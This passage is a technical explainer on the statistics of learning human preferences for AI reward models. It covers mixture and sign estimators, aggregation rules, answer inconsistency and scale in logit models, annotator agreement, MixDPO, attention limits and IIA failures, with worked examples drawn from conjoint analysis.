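Training EM-DPO on choices among three instead of pairs raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points for the two opposed types, but accuracy remained far below what the models achieved when the researchers knew each person's type. For the third type, one model for everybody did better than either version of EM-DPO. The researchers also matched the best copy to each type afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether a chatbot could find the right copy for a new user.

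The "necessity of ternary preferences" in the paper's subtitle holds only if each person answers once. Repeated choices by the same person can also separate differences in taste from noise, as in mixed logit. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that many varied comparisons per person would work, but the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of features in the reward model.

### The Sign Estimator

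A developer who only has anonymous pairs can change the training method instead. The usual loss for a reward model depends on how far apart the two responses' scores are. In their Sign Estimator, Aouad and colleagues replace this loss with the number of pairs that the scoring function orders differently from the annotator. This number changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise, so they use a smooth approximation that becomes steeper during training.

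They prove that the Sign Estimator finds the ranking by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, so that a value 2 units above the average is as common as one 2 units below. The majority then prefers whichever response has the higher average utility, though the size of the majority doesn't measure how much higher it is. The accuracy and brevity example meets this condition, so with enough data the Sign Estimator would learn that brevity is worth nothing on average, which the standard method gets wrong. A mixed logit model with normally distributed part-worths also meets the condition.

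The population in the 70/30 example isn't symmetric. A wins 53% of the picks, so the Sign Estimator also ranks A first. Anonymous pairs can't confirm that a population is symmetric, because they don't reveal the full distribution of values.

To test the method on less tidy preferences, Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", each a language model prompted with one real person's answers to a long survey. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response to another in 43,834 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. The researchers fitted a linear utility function with 2,880 features to each twin, averaged these functions to get the population's true preferences, and simulated individual picks for training.

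The standard method's estimate pointed 63° away from the true average, where 90° would mean no relation. The Sign Estimator cut this error by nearly 35%, to 41°. It also reduced the share of pairs that the model ranked differently from the true average from about 12% to 8%. When the researchers multiplied the variance between twins by twelve, it reduced the share from 18% to 11%. The twins' preferences weren't symmetric, so the Sign Estimator can help even when its symmetry assumption fails.

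These figures depend on how well the twins represent people. In earlier research, language models given part of a person's survey answers predicted the rest with about 88% accuracy, but that doesn't show they can predict which chatbot responses the person would like. The twins also disagreed only mildly. For a typical pair of responses, two twins' chances of preferring the first one differed by 10 percentage points on average. According to the ICML 2026 summary of *The Sign Estimator*, the method also predicted preferences better than the standard method on real human feedback. Such data can show whether a model predicts people's choices, but not whether it estimates their average utility correctly, because nobody can observe that utility.

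The method also needs a lot of data. Aouad and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as many comparisons. For most estimators, it takes four times as many.

### Limits without information about annotators

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method for recovering the ranking by average utility from anonymous pairs works for every population. Roughly, one of their proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's utilities by 100, and adds indifferent people until the original group makes up 1% of the total. Average utility hasn't changed, but no response can now win more than 50.5% of its comparisons. With larger multiples and proportionally more indifferent people, the picks look more and more like coin flips, while the ranking by average utility stays the same.

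This doesn't contradict the Sign Estimator's guarantee, because that guarantee assumes symmetry, which rules out many populations. Linear utility can help too, because the logit curve is almost straight when two responses are nearly equal. Suppose response C differs from B in the same way as A does, but only a tenth as much. The 70% now prefer C by 0.1 and the 30% prefer B by 0.3, so C wins 49.5% of the time and the picks correctly favour B. But a developer would need more than 40,000 answers to distinguish 49.5% from 50%, and annotators may not notice such a small difference.

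Knowing that the same person made two comparisons is enough for a partial correction. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of comparisons to estimate how much people's preferences vary, and add a term for this variance to the usual formula:

$$P(\text{A wins}) \approx \sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,\mathrm{Var}(d)$$

Here $d$ is a person's preference for A over B in logit units, $\bar d$ is its average, $\sigma$ is the logit curve and $\sigma''$ is its second derivative. In the 70/30 example, the usual formula with the true average of −0.2 predicts that A wins 45% of comparisons. The corrected formula predicts 49%, and A actually wins 53%. The correction explains a little over half of the gap but does not account for the effect of a lopsided population.

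Developers can learn the exact average if every type of user judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues have a training method that then finds the best policy for average utility, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose there are two equally large types, one of which prefers A by 1 and the other B by 3. Both pick A 3.5% of the time and both pick B 25.6% of the time. The log of the ratio of these figures is −2, the sum of the two preferences (1 and −3), and half of that is the average, −1. But the types disagree on the other 71% of comparisons, which the method discards. With ten types that are all indifferent, only one comparison in 512 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can use the rest of the data and still be sure of finding the right answer. Their alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average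 the scores, which takes more computing and storage.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues propose using response times. Their model assumes that people gather evidence until they favour one option strongly enough, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. In the 70/30 example, the people who prefer B would tend to answer faster, so their response times would partly show how strong their preference is, which their choices alone don't. A developer would have to separate the time annotators spend deciding from the time they spend reading, since long responses take longer to read whatever the annotator's preference.

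### How many answers does a personalised model need?

A separate model for each person or group avoids averaging across them, but it needs enough answers to learn what that person or group wants. Estimating a person's values from scratch takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are features. The linear model of the digital twins would need 2,880 comparisons per person, and more in practice because single picks are noisy.

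Researchers need fewer comparisons from each person if people resemble each other. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds personalised reward models from patterns that many users share, much as hierarchical Bayes draws on the whole sample to estimate each person's preferences. If tastes mostly vary in how long and how formal an answer should be, the model has to learn only two numbers for a new user.

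Even then, the number of answers needed depends on how much people differ. If two equally common types of user value brevity at +2 and −2, one comparison identifies a new user's type with 88% accuracy, as in the latent class example. If the types instead pick the short answer 55% and 45% of the time, a gap similar to the average between digital twins, five comparisons give only 59% accuracy, and reaching 90% takes about 160. Asking about the pairs on which the types differ most would reduce the number of comparisons needed.

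Aouad and colleagues gave each simulated user five comparisons and tested a latent class method, which sorts users into groups. Using two groups improved on the standard model, but using three or five did worse than using two. The Sign Estimator did better than all of these models without using information about who gave each answer. In the PRISM data, a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate what individuals reward.

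Longer histories don't guarantee a benefit either. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 people from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions each. EM-DPO predicted answers with an average accuracy of 73.5% across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for a single model trained on everybody. Models trained with the correct country labels reached only 74.0%, so there was little to gain from separating the groups.

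### Average utility, majority preference or separate models

Even if researchers knew everyone's preferences exactly, they would still have to choose between A and B for the users in the first example. B has the higher average utility because the 30% would lose more from A than the 70% would gain. Aouad and colleagues defend choosing by average utility with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that if individuals and society both choose consistently under risk, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities.

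Shirali and colleagues also point out that choices reveal only differences in utility, so a constant can be added to all of one group's utilities without changing any data. Some rules give different answers depending on that constant, such as choosing the response whose worst-off group does best. A weighted average ranks the responses the same way whatever the constant is, and equal weights are the natural choice.

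However, logit units measure preferences relative to the randomness in a person's answers. The 30% might just answer more consistently than the others, rather than care more. Adding up everyone's utilities would then give more weight to people who answer consistently. Harsanyi's theorem also concerns utilities derived from choices between gambles, which annotators don't make.

Majority preference avoids comparing one person's utility with another's. Each person counts once, and nobody gains influence by having, or pretending to have, stronger feelings. That makes it easier to defend to people who have to share one system, and it favours A in the example. But three responses can form a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The response that wins most comparisons also isn't always the one most people prefer. If 55% of users prefer A by 0.2 and 45% prefer B by 3, A wins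 only 32% of comparisons. A standard reward model therefore doesn't consistently follow either majority preference or average utility. It would score B higher here, as average utility does, but in the 70/30 example it scores the majority's choice higher, and average utility doesn't.

Separate models would give A to the 70% and B to the 30%, so everyone would get the answer they prefer and the developer wouldn't have to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. For matters of taste such as length or tone, this is hard to improve on if the model can identify each user's preference. But Shirali and colleagues point out that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. A single policy is necessary when the system can't identify the user's type.

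For that situation, Chidambaram and colleagues propose minimising the largest regret, meaning the most that any group loses compared with having its own model. Regret is a difference in utility, so the unknown constants cancel out. In the 70/30 example, this rule chooses B, where the majority loses 1 unit, over A, where the minority loses 3. In their simulation with four countries, the largest regret was 1.73 under this rule, compared with 3.18 under one standard model. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead aim for a policy that reflects groups in proportion to their size, with a setting that moves it towards the response that beats every other in pairwise comparisons. A developer has to choose among these rules before choosing an estimator, because an estimator that works well for one rule can be wrong for another.

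## What does inconsistency in the answers do to the estimates?

When people see the same conjoint question twice within a few minutes, about a quarter of them change their answer. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) measures this in 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents and shows how it distorts the estimates.

They repeated eight published political science studies, on topics such as immigrants, election candidates, housing developments and climate agreements. For this part of the work, 3,289 Americans each took two of the eight surveys. In each survey they made five choices between two profiles, then saw the first pair again with left and right switched. Depending on the study, 73% to 81% of people chose the same profile both times, with an average of 77%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The researchers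 had already dropped people who failed an attention check. None of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question, so memory probably didn't raise the figures.

The new surveys still reproduced the published results well. Clayton and colleagues compared 170 average effects with the originals, and in a typical study the two sets had a correlation of 0.9. Inconsistent answers can therefore produce stable averages, but those averages can still be wrong because the same kind of error distorts them every time.

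People seem to be less consistent in conjoint surveys because the choices are complicated. In another of the surveys, people chose between candidates and also answered ordinary questions about party, affirmative action and the size of government. A week later, 80% repeated their choice of candidate, while 87% to 97% repeated their answers to the ordinary questions.

### Correcting for swapped answers

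Suppose each person truly prefers one of the two profiles, but each answer has a probability $t$ of coming out the wrong way round. The two answers match if both are right or both are swapped:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-t)^2 + t^2$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2 \times \text{agreement} - 1}}{2}$$

With an agreement of 75%, $t$, the share of answers that are wrong, is about 0.15. This is lower than the 25% of people who contradict themselves because an error in either of two answers can cause a contradiction.

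Suppose that, without errors, people would choose a chatbot's answer 60% of the time when it is short and 40% of the time when it is long. Swaps turn some of the 60% into rejections and some of the other 40% into choices, so the measured share for short answers is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15, or about 57%. The share for long answers rises to about 43%. The measured effect of brevity is therefore 14 points instead of the true 20. In general, the measured effect is $1-2t$ times the true one, which is 71% at this level of agreement. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the measured effect by $1-2t$.

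Random errors in ratings don't shrink average effects in this way, because a rating is as likely to be too high as too low, so the errors cancel out. An error in a choice between two options can only be towards the option the person doesn't prefer.

A researcher can estimate $t$ by adding one repeated question to the end of a survey. Clayton and colleagues also found a way to estimate it from old surveys without repeats. They took pairs of questions answered by the same person and counted how many attributes differed between them. The more attributes differed, the less often the answers agreed. They extended this trend back to zero differences, equivalent to a repeated question, and the result was close to the directly measured agreement in all eight studies.

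### Corrections that change the conclusion

The correction always makes a single average effect larger. Its effect on differences between groups is harder to predict, because some groups answer less consistently than others. Suppose the true effect of brevity is to raise the chance of choosing an answer by 20 points among younger people and by 16 among older people. If 68% of the younger group and 82% of the older group repeat their answers, the measured effects are 12 and 12.8 points. Older people then appear to care slightly more about brevity, when younger people actually care more.

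Clayton and colleagues found that younger, male and non-white respondents were often less consistent. When they corrected 4,422 differences between groups in the eight studies, about 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed sign. The count includes many differences that nobody would have reported, but three examples show that published conclusions can change too:

- In a study of where people want to live, Democrats and Republicans had seemed to agree about rich neighbourhoods. After the correction, Democrats were about four points more opposed to them.
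- Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners. The correction reversed this.
- Men and women had differed by four points in how they judged immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorization. The corrected difference was half a point, and no longer statistically significant.

The size of the correction depends on how the errors arise. Clayton and colleagues assume that a swap is unrelated to which profile a person prefers, and they use one error rate for all pairs. In the random utility model, by contrast, people mostly swap when two options are nearly equal to them. Suppose both the lasting differences in utility and the random terms follow normal distributions, and let $r$ be the lasting share of the total variance. Then

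$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

and small effects shrink to $\sqrt{r}$ of their true size. An agreement of 75% gives an $r$ of 0.71, so the effects shrink to 84%. Dividing by 0.71, as the swapping formula requires, would then make the effects about a fifth too large.

Clayton and colleagues have some evidence for their simpler assumption. They tested whether people were more consistent when the two profiles differed more, and found no systematic pattern in realistic surveys. In a separate experiment with 48 pairs of news articles, they found no clear evidence that consistency depended on the pair. But one person can find a pair hard to choose between while another clearly prefers one option, and averaging over many people could hide this difference. The correction also applies only to choices between two options, so ratings and rankings would need their own corrections.

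### Scale and taste in the logit model

Estimates from a logit model don't separate the strength of people's preferences from the consistency of their answers. Each estimate is a part-worth multiplied by a scale factor, which is larger when the random term is smaller. Suppose two groups both value accuracy at 2 and brevity at 1, but the second group's random term is twice as large. If the estimates for the first group are 2 and 1, those for the second will be 1 and 0.5. A researcher who compares them directly will wrongly conclude that the second group cares half as much about accuracy.

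Ratios of the estimates avoid the problem because they don't depend on scale. Accuracy is worth twice as much as brevity in both groups. The amount people would pay for a feature is also a ratio, so scale doesn't affect it either.

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test based on this idea. The researcher first fits separate part-worths to each group, then fits a model in which the groups share part-worths and differ only in scale. If the shared model fits nearly as well, there is no good evidence that the groups want different things. In the example, the shared model would fit perfectly, with a relative scale of one half. If the second group valued accuracy at 1 and brevity at 2, no change of scale would make the two groups' estimates match.

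Later researchers tried to separate each person's scale from their tastes. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) examines the argument that much of the apparent variation in taste is really variation in scale, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others. Its model gives each person a random scale as well as random part-worths, and the paper compares it with simpler models on ten data sets.

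Hess and Rose call such attempts "misguided" in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* If people differ only in scale, their part-worths for accuracy and brevity rise and fall together, for example 1 and 0.5 for one person and 4 and 2 for another. An ordinary mixed logit model captures this if it allows part-worths to be correlated. But people who care more about everything produce the same pattern. Hess and Rose argue that the newer models fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions. Hess and Train (2017) show in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* that the generalized model is a restricted form of mixed logit.

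The algebra supports Hess and Rose, but their objection applies to purely random differences in scale. Researchers can still test whether scale varies with something they have measured, as Swait and Louviere did with groups. Hess and Rose also accept that another kind of measurement could help.

Repeating a question can't separate carelessness from weak preferences, because a careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with weak ones can contradict themselves equally often. The swapping correction avoids this problem because it estimates only which profile a person prefers, however slightly, so it doesn't measure how much the person cares.

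### How scale changed the price of a smartwatch

Scale doesn't affect what people would pay for a feature, but it does affect forecasts of market share and therefore of price. The higher the scale, the more customers a small price cut wins, and the further competitors push prices down.

Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019), in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, tested how much this matters with 1,044 people in the United States. Half saw realistic pictures of smartwatches that they could view from several angles, and half saw mostly text. Within each half, some people had a small chance of receiving a prize that depended on their answers. Three weeks later everyone chose among twelve watches, or none, in a task meant to resemble a real market. The researchers estimated scale from the survey answers, then adjusted it to fit the later choices:

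| | Text, no incentive | Realistic images and incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Scale in the survey | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Scale adjusted to choices three weeks later | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The figures are relative to the top left cell. People who saw text seemed the most consistent during the survey, but this didn't carry over to the later task. Hauser and colleagues suggest that text is easy to answer consistently, perhaps because it leaves out much of what people consider when they shop. The model from the survey with realistic images and incentives predicted 39% of later choices, compared with 24% for the text survey without incentives. Realistic images alone raised the adjusted scale from 0.35 to 0.53, while incentives alone raised it only to 0.41.

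The researchers then calculated the prices that two competing firms would charge. The price varied by $158 over the range of scales they considered. With almost 12 million Apple Watches sold in 2016, that difference would amount to more than $1.8 billion in revenue. Scale also changed which product a firm should sell. About two thirds of respondents preferred a silver watch to a gold one. If the first firm sold silver, the second would earn more from gold when scale was above about 0.6, because selling different colours reduced price competition. Below 0.6, it would earn more by also selling silver. The second firm would therefore choose gold based on the unadjusted text survey but silver based on the adjusted one.

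The later task was still an experiment, and nobody observed these prices in a real market. But the task was a harder test than the usual holdout question, and it shows that consistency within a survey is a poor measure of quality.

### How often annotators agree

Reward-model researchers more often report whether annotators agree with each other than whether one annotator gives the same answer twice. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports an early test in which trained in-house annotators and members of the public judged 209 pairs of responses. The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one group preferred one response and the other called a tie.

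More recent figures are similar, even among experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports written by AI systems. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts.

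The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for models trained on these labels, and considers its own model, at 65.7%, close to it. But a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because it doesn't have to copy their individual errors. If each expert independently departs from a shared view 17% of the time, two experts agree 71.4% of the time, by the formula for swapped answers. A model that had learned the shared view would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts 92% of the time. The room for improvement could therefore be much larger than six points.

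When the same person judges a pair twice, differences between people's tastes can't explain a changed answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of personalised chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. This fits the random utility model, in which close comparisons produce more errors, but with so few comparisons the gap could easily be chance. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

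Some researchers want to use inconsistency to identify unreliable labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes an inconsistency ratio for each annotator as a sign of whether that annotator's stated preferences are valid.

As in the political surveys, averages can be stable even if individual answers aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, split its human judgments randomly in half and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.97 to 0.98 out of 1. A developer with enough labels can therefore expect new labels to give nearly the same result, including any distortion that the errors cause.

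### What noise does to a trained chatbot

Swapped labels reduce the differences between the scores in a reward model, and they reduce large differences most. Suppose 15% of labels are swapped at random:

| True share preferring the better response | True difference in score | Measured share | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 66% | 0.67 |
| 88% | 2 | 77% | 1.19 |
| 98% | 4 | 84% | 1.64 |

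Even if everyone preferred the same response, it would win only 85% of comparisons, and the learned difference would be 1.73. A reward model trained on such labels underestimates how much worse a terrible response is than a mediocre one.

This affects the chatbot because training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the best balance gives each response a probability

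$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often, the better one's correct score is 2 points higher, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. With correct scores, the trained chatbot writes the better response 98% of the time. With the learned difference of 1.19, it does so 92% of the time, so noise in the answers has an effect like that of a heavier penalty.

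Noise shrinks some differences more than others, so the developer can't fully compensate for it by lowering $\lambda$. If random swaps caused all the disagreement among the experts who judged research reports, differences in winning shares would shrink to 71% of their true size in law and 59% in the arts. With a single $\lambda$, training would then change the chatbot's writing about the arts less than its writing about law, even if people cared equally about both. Lowering $\lambda$ enough for the arts would make the chatbot follow the reward model, including its mistakes, more closely in law.

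### Letting the strength of preference vary

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, borrow from mixed logit to deal with this variation. In direct preference optimisation, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of $\sigma(\lambda \Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logit curve. $\Delta$ measures how much training has raised the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The number $\lambda$, usually 0.1, thus also sets how strongly every preference counts. MixDPO instead draws $\lambda$ from a distribution, learns that distribution during training, and averages:

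$$P(\text{preferred response wins}) = E_\lambda\left[\sigma(\lambda \Delta)\right]$$

They trained two small language models on three datasets, with either a log-normal or a gamma distribution for $\lambda$. GPT-4 Turbo compared the responses to 425 prompts per dataset with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won:

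| Dataset | Model | Fixed $\lambda$ | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The log-normal version did at least as well as the standard method in all six tests, but the improvement was statistically significant only for Pythia on PRISM. The gamma version did significantly better in two tests and significantly worse in two others, by 11 and 17 points, both on the Anthropic data. Imai and colleagues expected little difference on that data because the annotators' preferences should be more uniform, so the losses need an explanation. The log-normal version is the safer choice,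 and it added only about 2% to training time.

These results don't show that MixDPO has measured how strongly different people feel, because it could work by tolerating errors even if everybody felt equally strongly. It doesn't use information about who made each choice, so averaging over $\lambda$ just replaces the logit curve with another curve. The new curve adds less loss for confident mistakes, so a swapped label does less damage. For example, if the model favours the rejected response by 4, a $\lambda$ equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5 adds 2.8 to the loss, whereas a fixed $\lambda$ of 2 adds 8. Hess and Rose made a similar objection to the random-scale models in economics.

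Imai and colleagues also report that on PRISM the larger Pythia model separated preferred from rejected responses by a wider margin for groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. But the margin is a difference in log-probabilities, which can grow just because the learned $\lambda$ is smaller. The share of each group's choices that the model orders correctly would be a better test.

### Close or hidden differences

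An even split between two responses can mean that they are equally good, or that annotators have missed an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting attention vary from one comparison to another. The log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell = \eta + a\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is now the difference in value that the annotator would see after careful study, $a$ is the attention that gets through, and $\eta$ is a bias, for instance towards the first or the more confident response. If one response contains a subtle but dangerous error, $\Delta$ is large but $a$ may be close to zero. A standard reward model treats the resulting 50:50 split as a sign that the responses are equally good.

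Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair. In Xing's example, response A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. B and C are identical except for an obvious mistake in C, while A takes a different approach and is hard to compare with either. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first.

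More labels of the same kind won't correct the ranking. Xing proves that choices alone can't generally separate value, attention and bias, because many combinations of the three give the same percentages. Even if a developer knew how attentive annotators were, inattention would increase the number of labels needed to find the better response. That number grows with $1/(a\Delta)^2$, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. The usual advice to ask about evenly matched pairs also fails when a pair looks even only because annotators missed something, since their answers then contain almost no information.

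Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The test used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. If a single score per model explained the votes, model A's lead over C in log-odds would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008), so a single score misses something, but not much. Xing acknowledges that combining votes from many people and prompts can produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention. The test would also miss some biases. For example, if annotators favour confident responses by a constant amount, a single score includes that bias and still fits their choices perfectly.

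Xing recommends experiments on how time, information and AI assistance change what annotators notice. A developer could start by taking some pairs that split annotators evenly and showing them to people with more time and access to the facts. If these people clearly favour one response, the original annotators probably missed a real difference.

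## What goes wrong when the options resemble each other?

Under the logit formula, a new option takes customers from the existing options in proportion to their shares. Dividing one choice probability by another shows why:

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \frac{e^{V_i}}{e^{V_j}}$$

The sum over all the options cancels out, so the third train in the first example didn't change the odds between the other two. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), lets researchers study a few brands without including the whole market. But it gives absurd results when some options are nearly the same.

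The economist Gerard Debreu made this objection in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music, and later writers changed the recordings to buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the car should keep its 50% and each bus should get 25%. The logit model has to keep the car's share equal to the red bus's, and it gives the blue bus the same utility as the red one. It therefore predicts a third for each, which raises the buses' combined share from 50% to 67%.

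### How choice researchers dealt with it

Nested logit puts similar options into groups, or nests. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) describes it as a middle ground between plain logit and a model in which any two options can be correlated. Each nest has a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which is smaller when its options are more alike. The chance of taking either bus is

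$$P(\text{bus}) = \frac{\left(e^{V_r/\lambda} + e^{V_b/\lambda}\right)^\lambda}{e^{V_c} + \left(e^{V_r/\lambda} + e^{V_b/\lambda}\right)^\lambda}$$

where $r$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the red bus, the blue bus and the car. With equal utilities, the buses get 67% if $\lambda$ is 1, which is the plain logit model, 59% if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and close to 50% if $\lambda$ is near zero. The analyst has to decide which options belong together, and IIA still holds within each nest.

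A correlated probit model needs no nests. The analyst instead estimates how strongly the random terms of each pair of options are correlated. If the three options are equally good on average, the random terms have equal variances and only the buses are correlated, by $\rho$, the car's share is

$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

This gives 33% at $\rho = 0$, 45% at 0.9 and 50% at 1. The cost is complexity, since ten options have 45 correlations.

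In market simulations, estimating each person's values separately removes much of the problem. Suppose half of the commuters prefer the car to a bus by 3 units and the other half prefer a bus by 3. If each person follows the logit formula, adding the blue bus lowers the car's share only from 50% to 47%, because few people were undecided between car and bus. Slides by Sawtooth Software describe similar products as a big issue in 1998, when most choice-based conjoint researchers still fitted a single logit model to everybody or used a few latent classes.

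Individual estimates don't help with a commuter who likes cars and buses equally, because that commuter's own model still gives each option a third. Bryan Orme proposed Randomized First Choice to address this. The simulator runs many imaginary shopping trips for each respondent. On each trip, it adds random amounts to the part-worths and assumes that the respondent buys the product with the highest total. Products with the same attribute levels receive the same random amounts, so their totals rise and fall together and they mostly compete with each other. Sawtooth Software's *Randomized First Choice* says that analysts can make the method essentially immune to IIA problems. The company's *Market Simulation Methods* says that it usually predicts holdout shares slightly better than the company's other simulation methods. Both claims come from the vendor, and the slight improvement suggests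 that the problem was already small in most of its datasets.

Greg Allenby and colleagues wanted to simulate the American car market, which has thousands of versions of a few hundred models. In Sawtooth Software's 2004 conference proceedings, they gave all versions of a model the same random term, as if their correlation were 1. The simulator finds each person's favourite version of every model and applies the logit formula only to these favourites. In an illustration with nine cars, the Ford Focus came in four versions and the Chevrolet Malibu in two. This method lowered the Focus's predicted share from 43% to 38% and raised the Malibu's from 18% to 32%. They didn't compare either forecast with sales, so the illustration shows only how much the assumption can change the forecast. They also consider IIA harmless in most conjoint surveys, which compare a few products of the same kind.

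### One GPT-3.5 answer against three from GPT-4

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) applied Debreu's objection to reward models. In their version, a chatbot guesses a person's favourite pet, and half of all people love dogs. If the possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline", half of the people should still choose "dog", but a logit model that scores the three equally gives it a probability of one third. Almost any chatbot response can be reworded without changing its meaning, so they argue that people's preferences for text can't satisfy IIA.

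A reward model that assumes IIA can therefore rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another, and each question offers two answers of the first kind and one of the second. If the majority splits evenly between its two answers, each gets 30% of the choices, and the minority's answer gets 40%. A logit model fits these shares by scoring the minority's answer ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, higher than each of the others. If each question offered one answer of each kind, the model would correctly score the majority's answer ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher.

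Xu and colleagues tested this with one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually answered briefly, and GPT-4 gave more information. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who were instructed to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. They chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, regardless of how many they were shown. A reward model trained on 800 pairs, with one response from each system, picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. A reward model trained on 800 sets, with one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, was right less than half the time and usually scored GPT-3.5 higher.

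The reversal happens because the three GPT-4 responses split 70% of the choices. Each gets 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 response, so a logit model that fits these shares predicts that GPT-3.5 will win 56% of direct contests. GPT-4 would have needed more than 75% of the choices to come out ahead. The experiment used simulated annotators and a small language model, but the arithmetic would be the same with newer systems.

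### Why pairs mostly avoid the problem

The failure needs at least two similar responses and a different one in the same question, which is impossible with pairs. Xu and colleagues work out how the risk grows with the number of responses. Suppose the starting model writes the kind of answer that most people want with probability $q$, each question shows $n$ responses, and people are indifferent between responses of the same kind. With enough data, training favours the minority's kind if the majority's share of the population is below

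$$F = \frac{q - q^n}{1 - q^n - (1-q)^n}$$

For pairs, $F$ is one half whatever $q$ is, so the kind of answer the majority prefers always wins. If $q$ is 0.8, $F$ is 66% for sets of four and 78% for sets of ten, so a 60% majority would lose in both cases. A starting model that already mostly produces what people want makes the failure more likely, because it fills the sets with similar good answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual method of fitting a reward model to pairs.

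Using pairs doesn't prevent this problem in every training method, though. Inclusive learning aims to match a chatbot's mix of answers to the population's mix of preferences, and it uses the chatbot's probability of writing a response as that response's score. Suppose there are two kinds of answer and 60% of people prefer the first. Each wording of the first kind should then be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. If both kinds have ten wordings, the chatbot writes the first kind 60% of the time, but if the second kind has 100 wordings, that share falls to 13%. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

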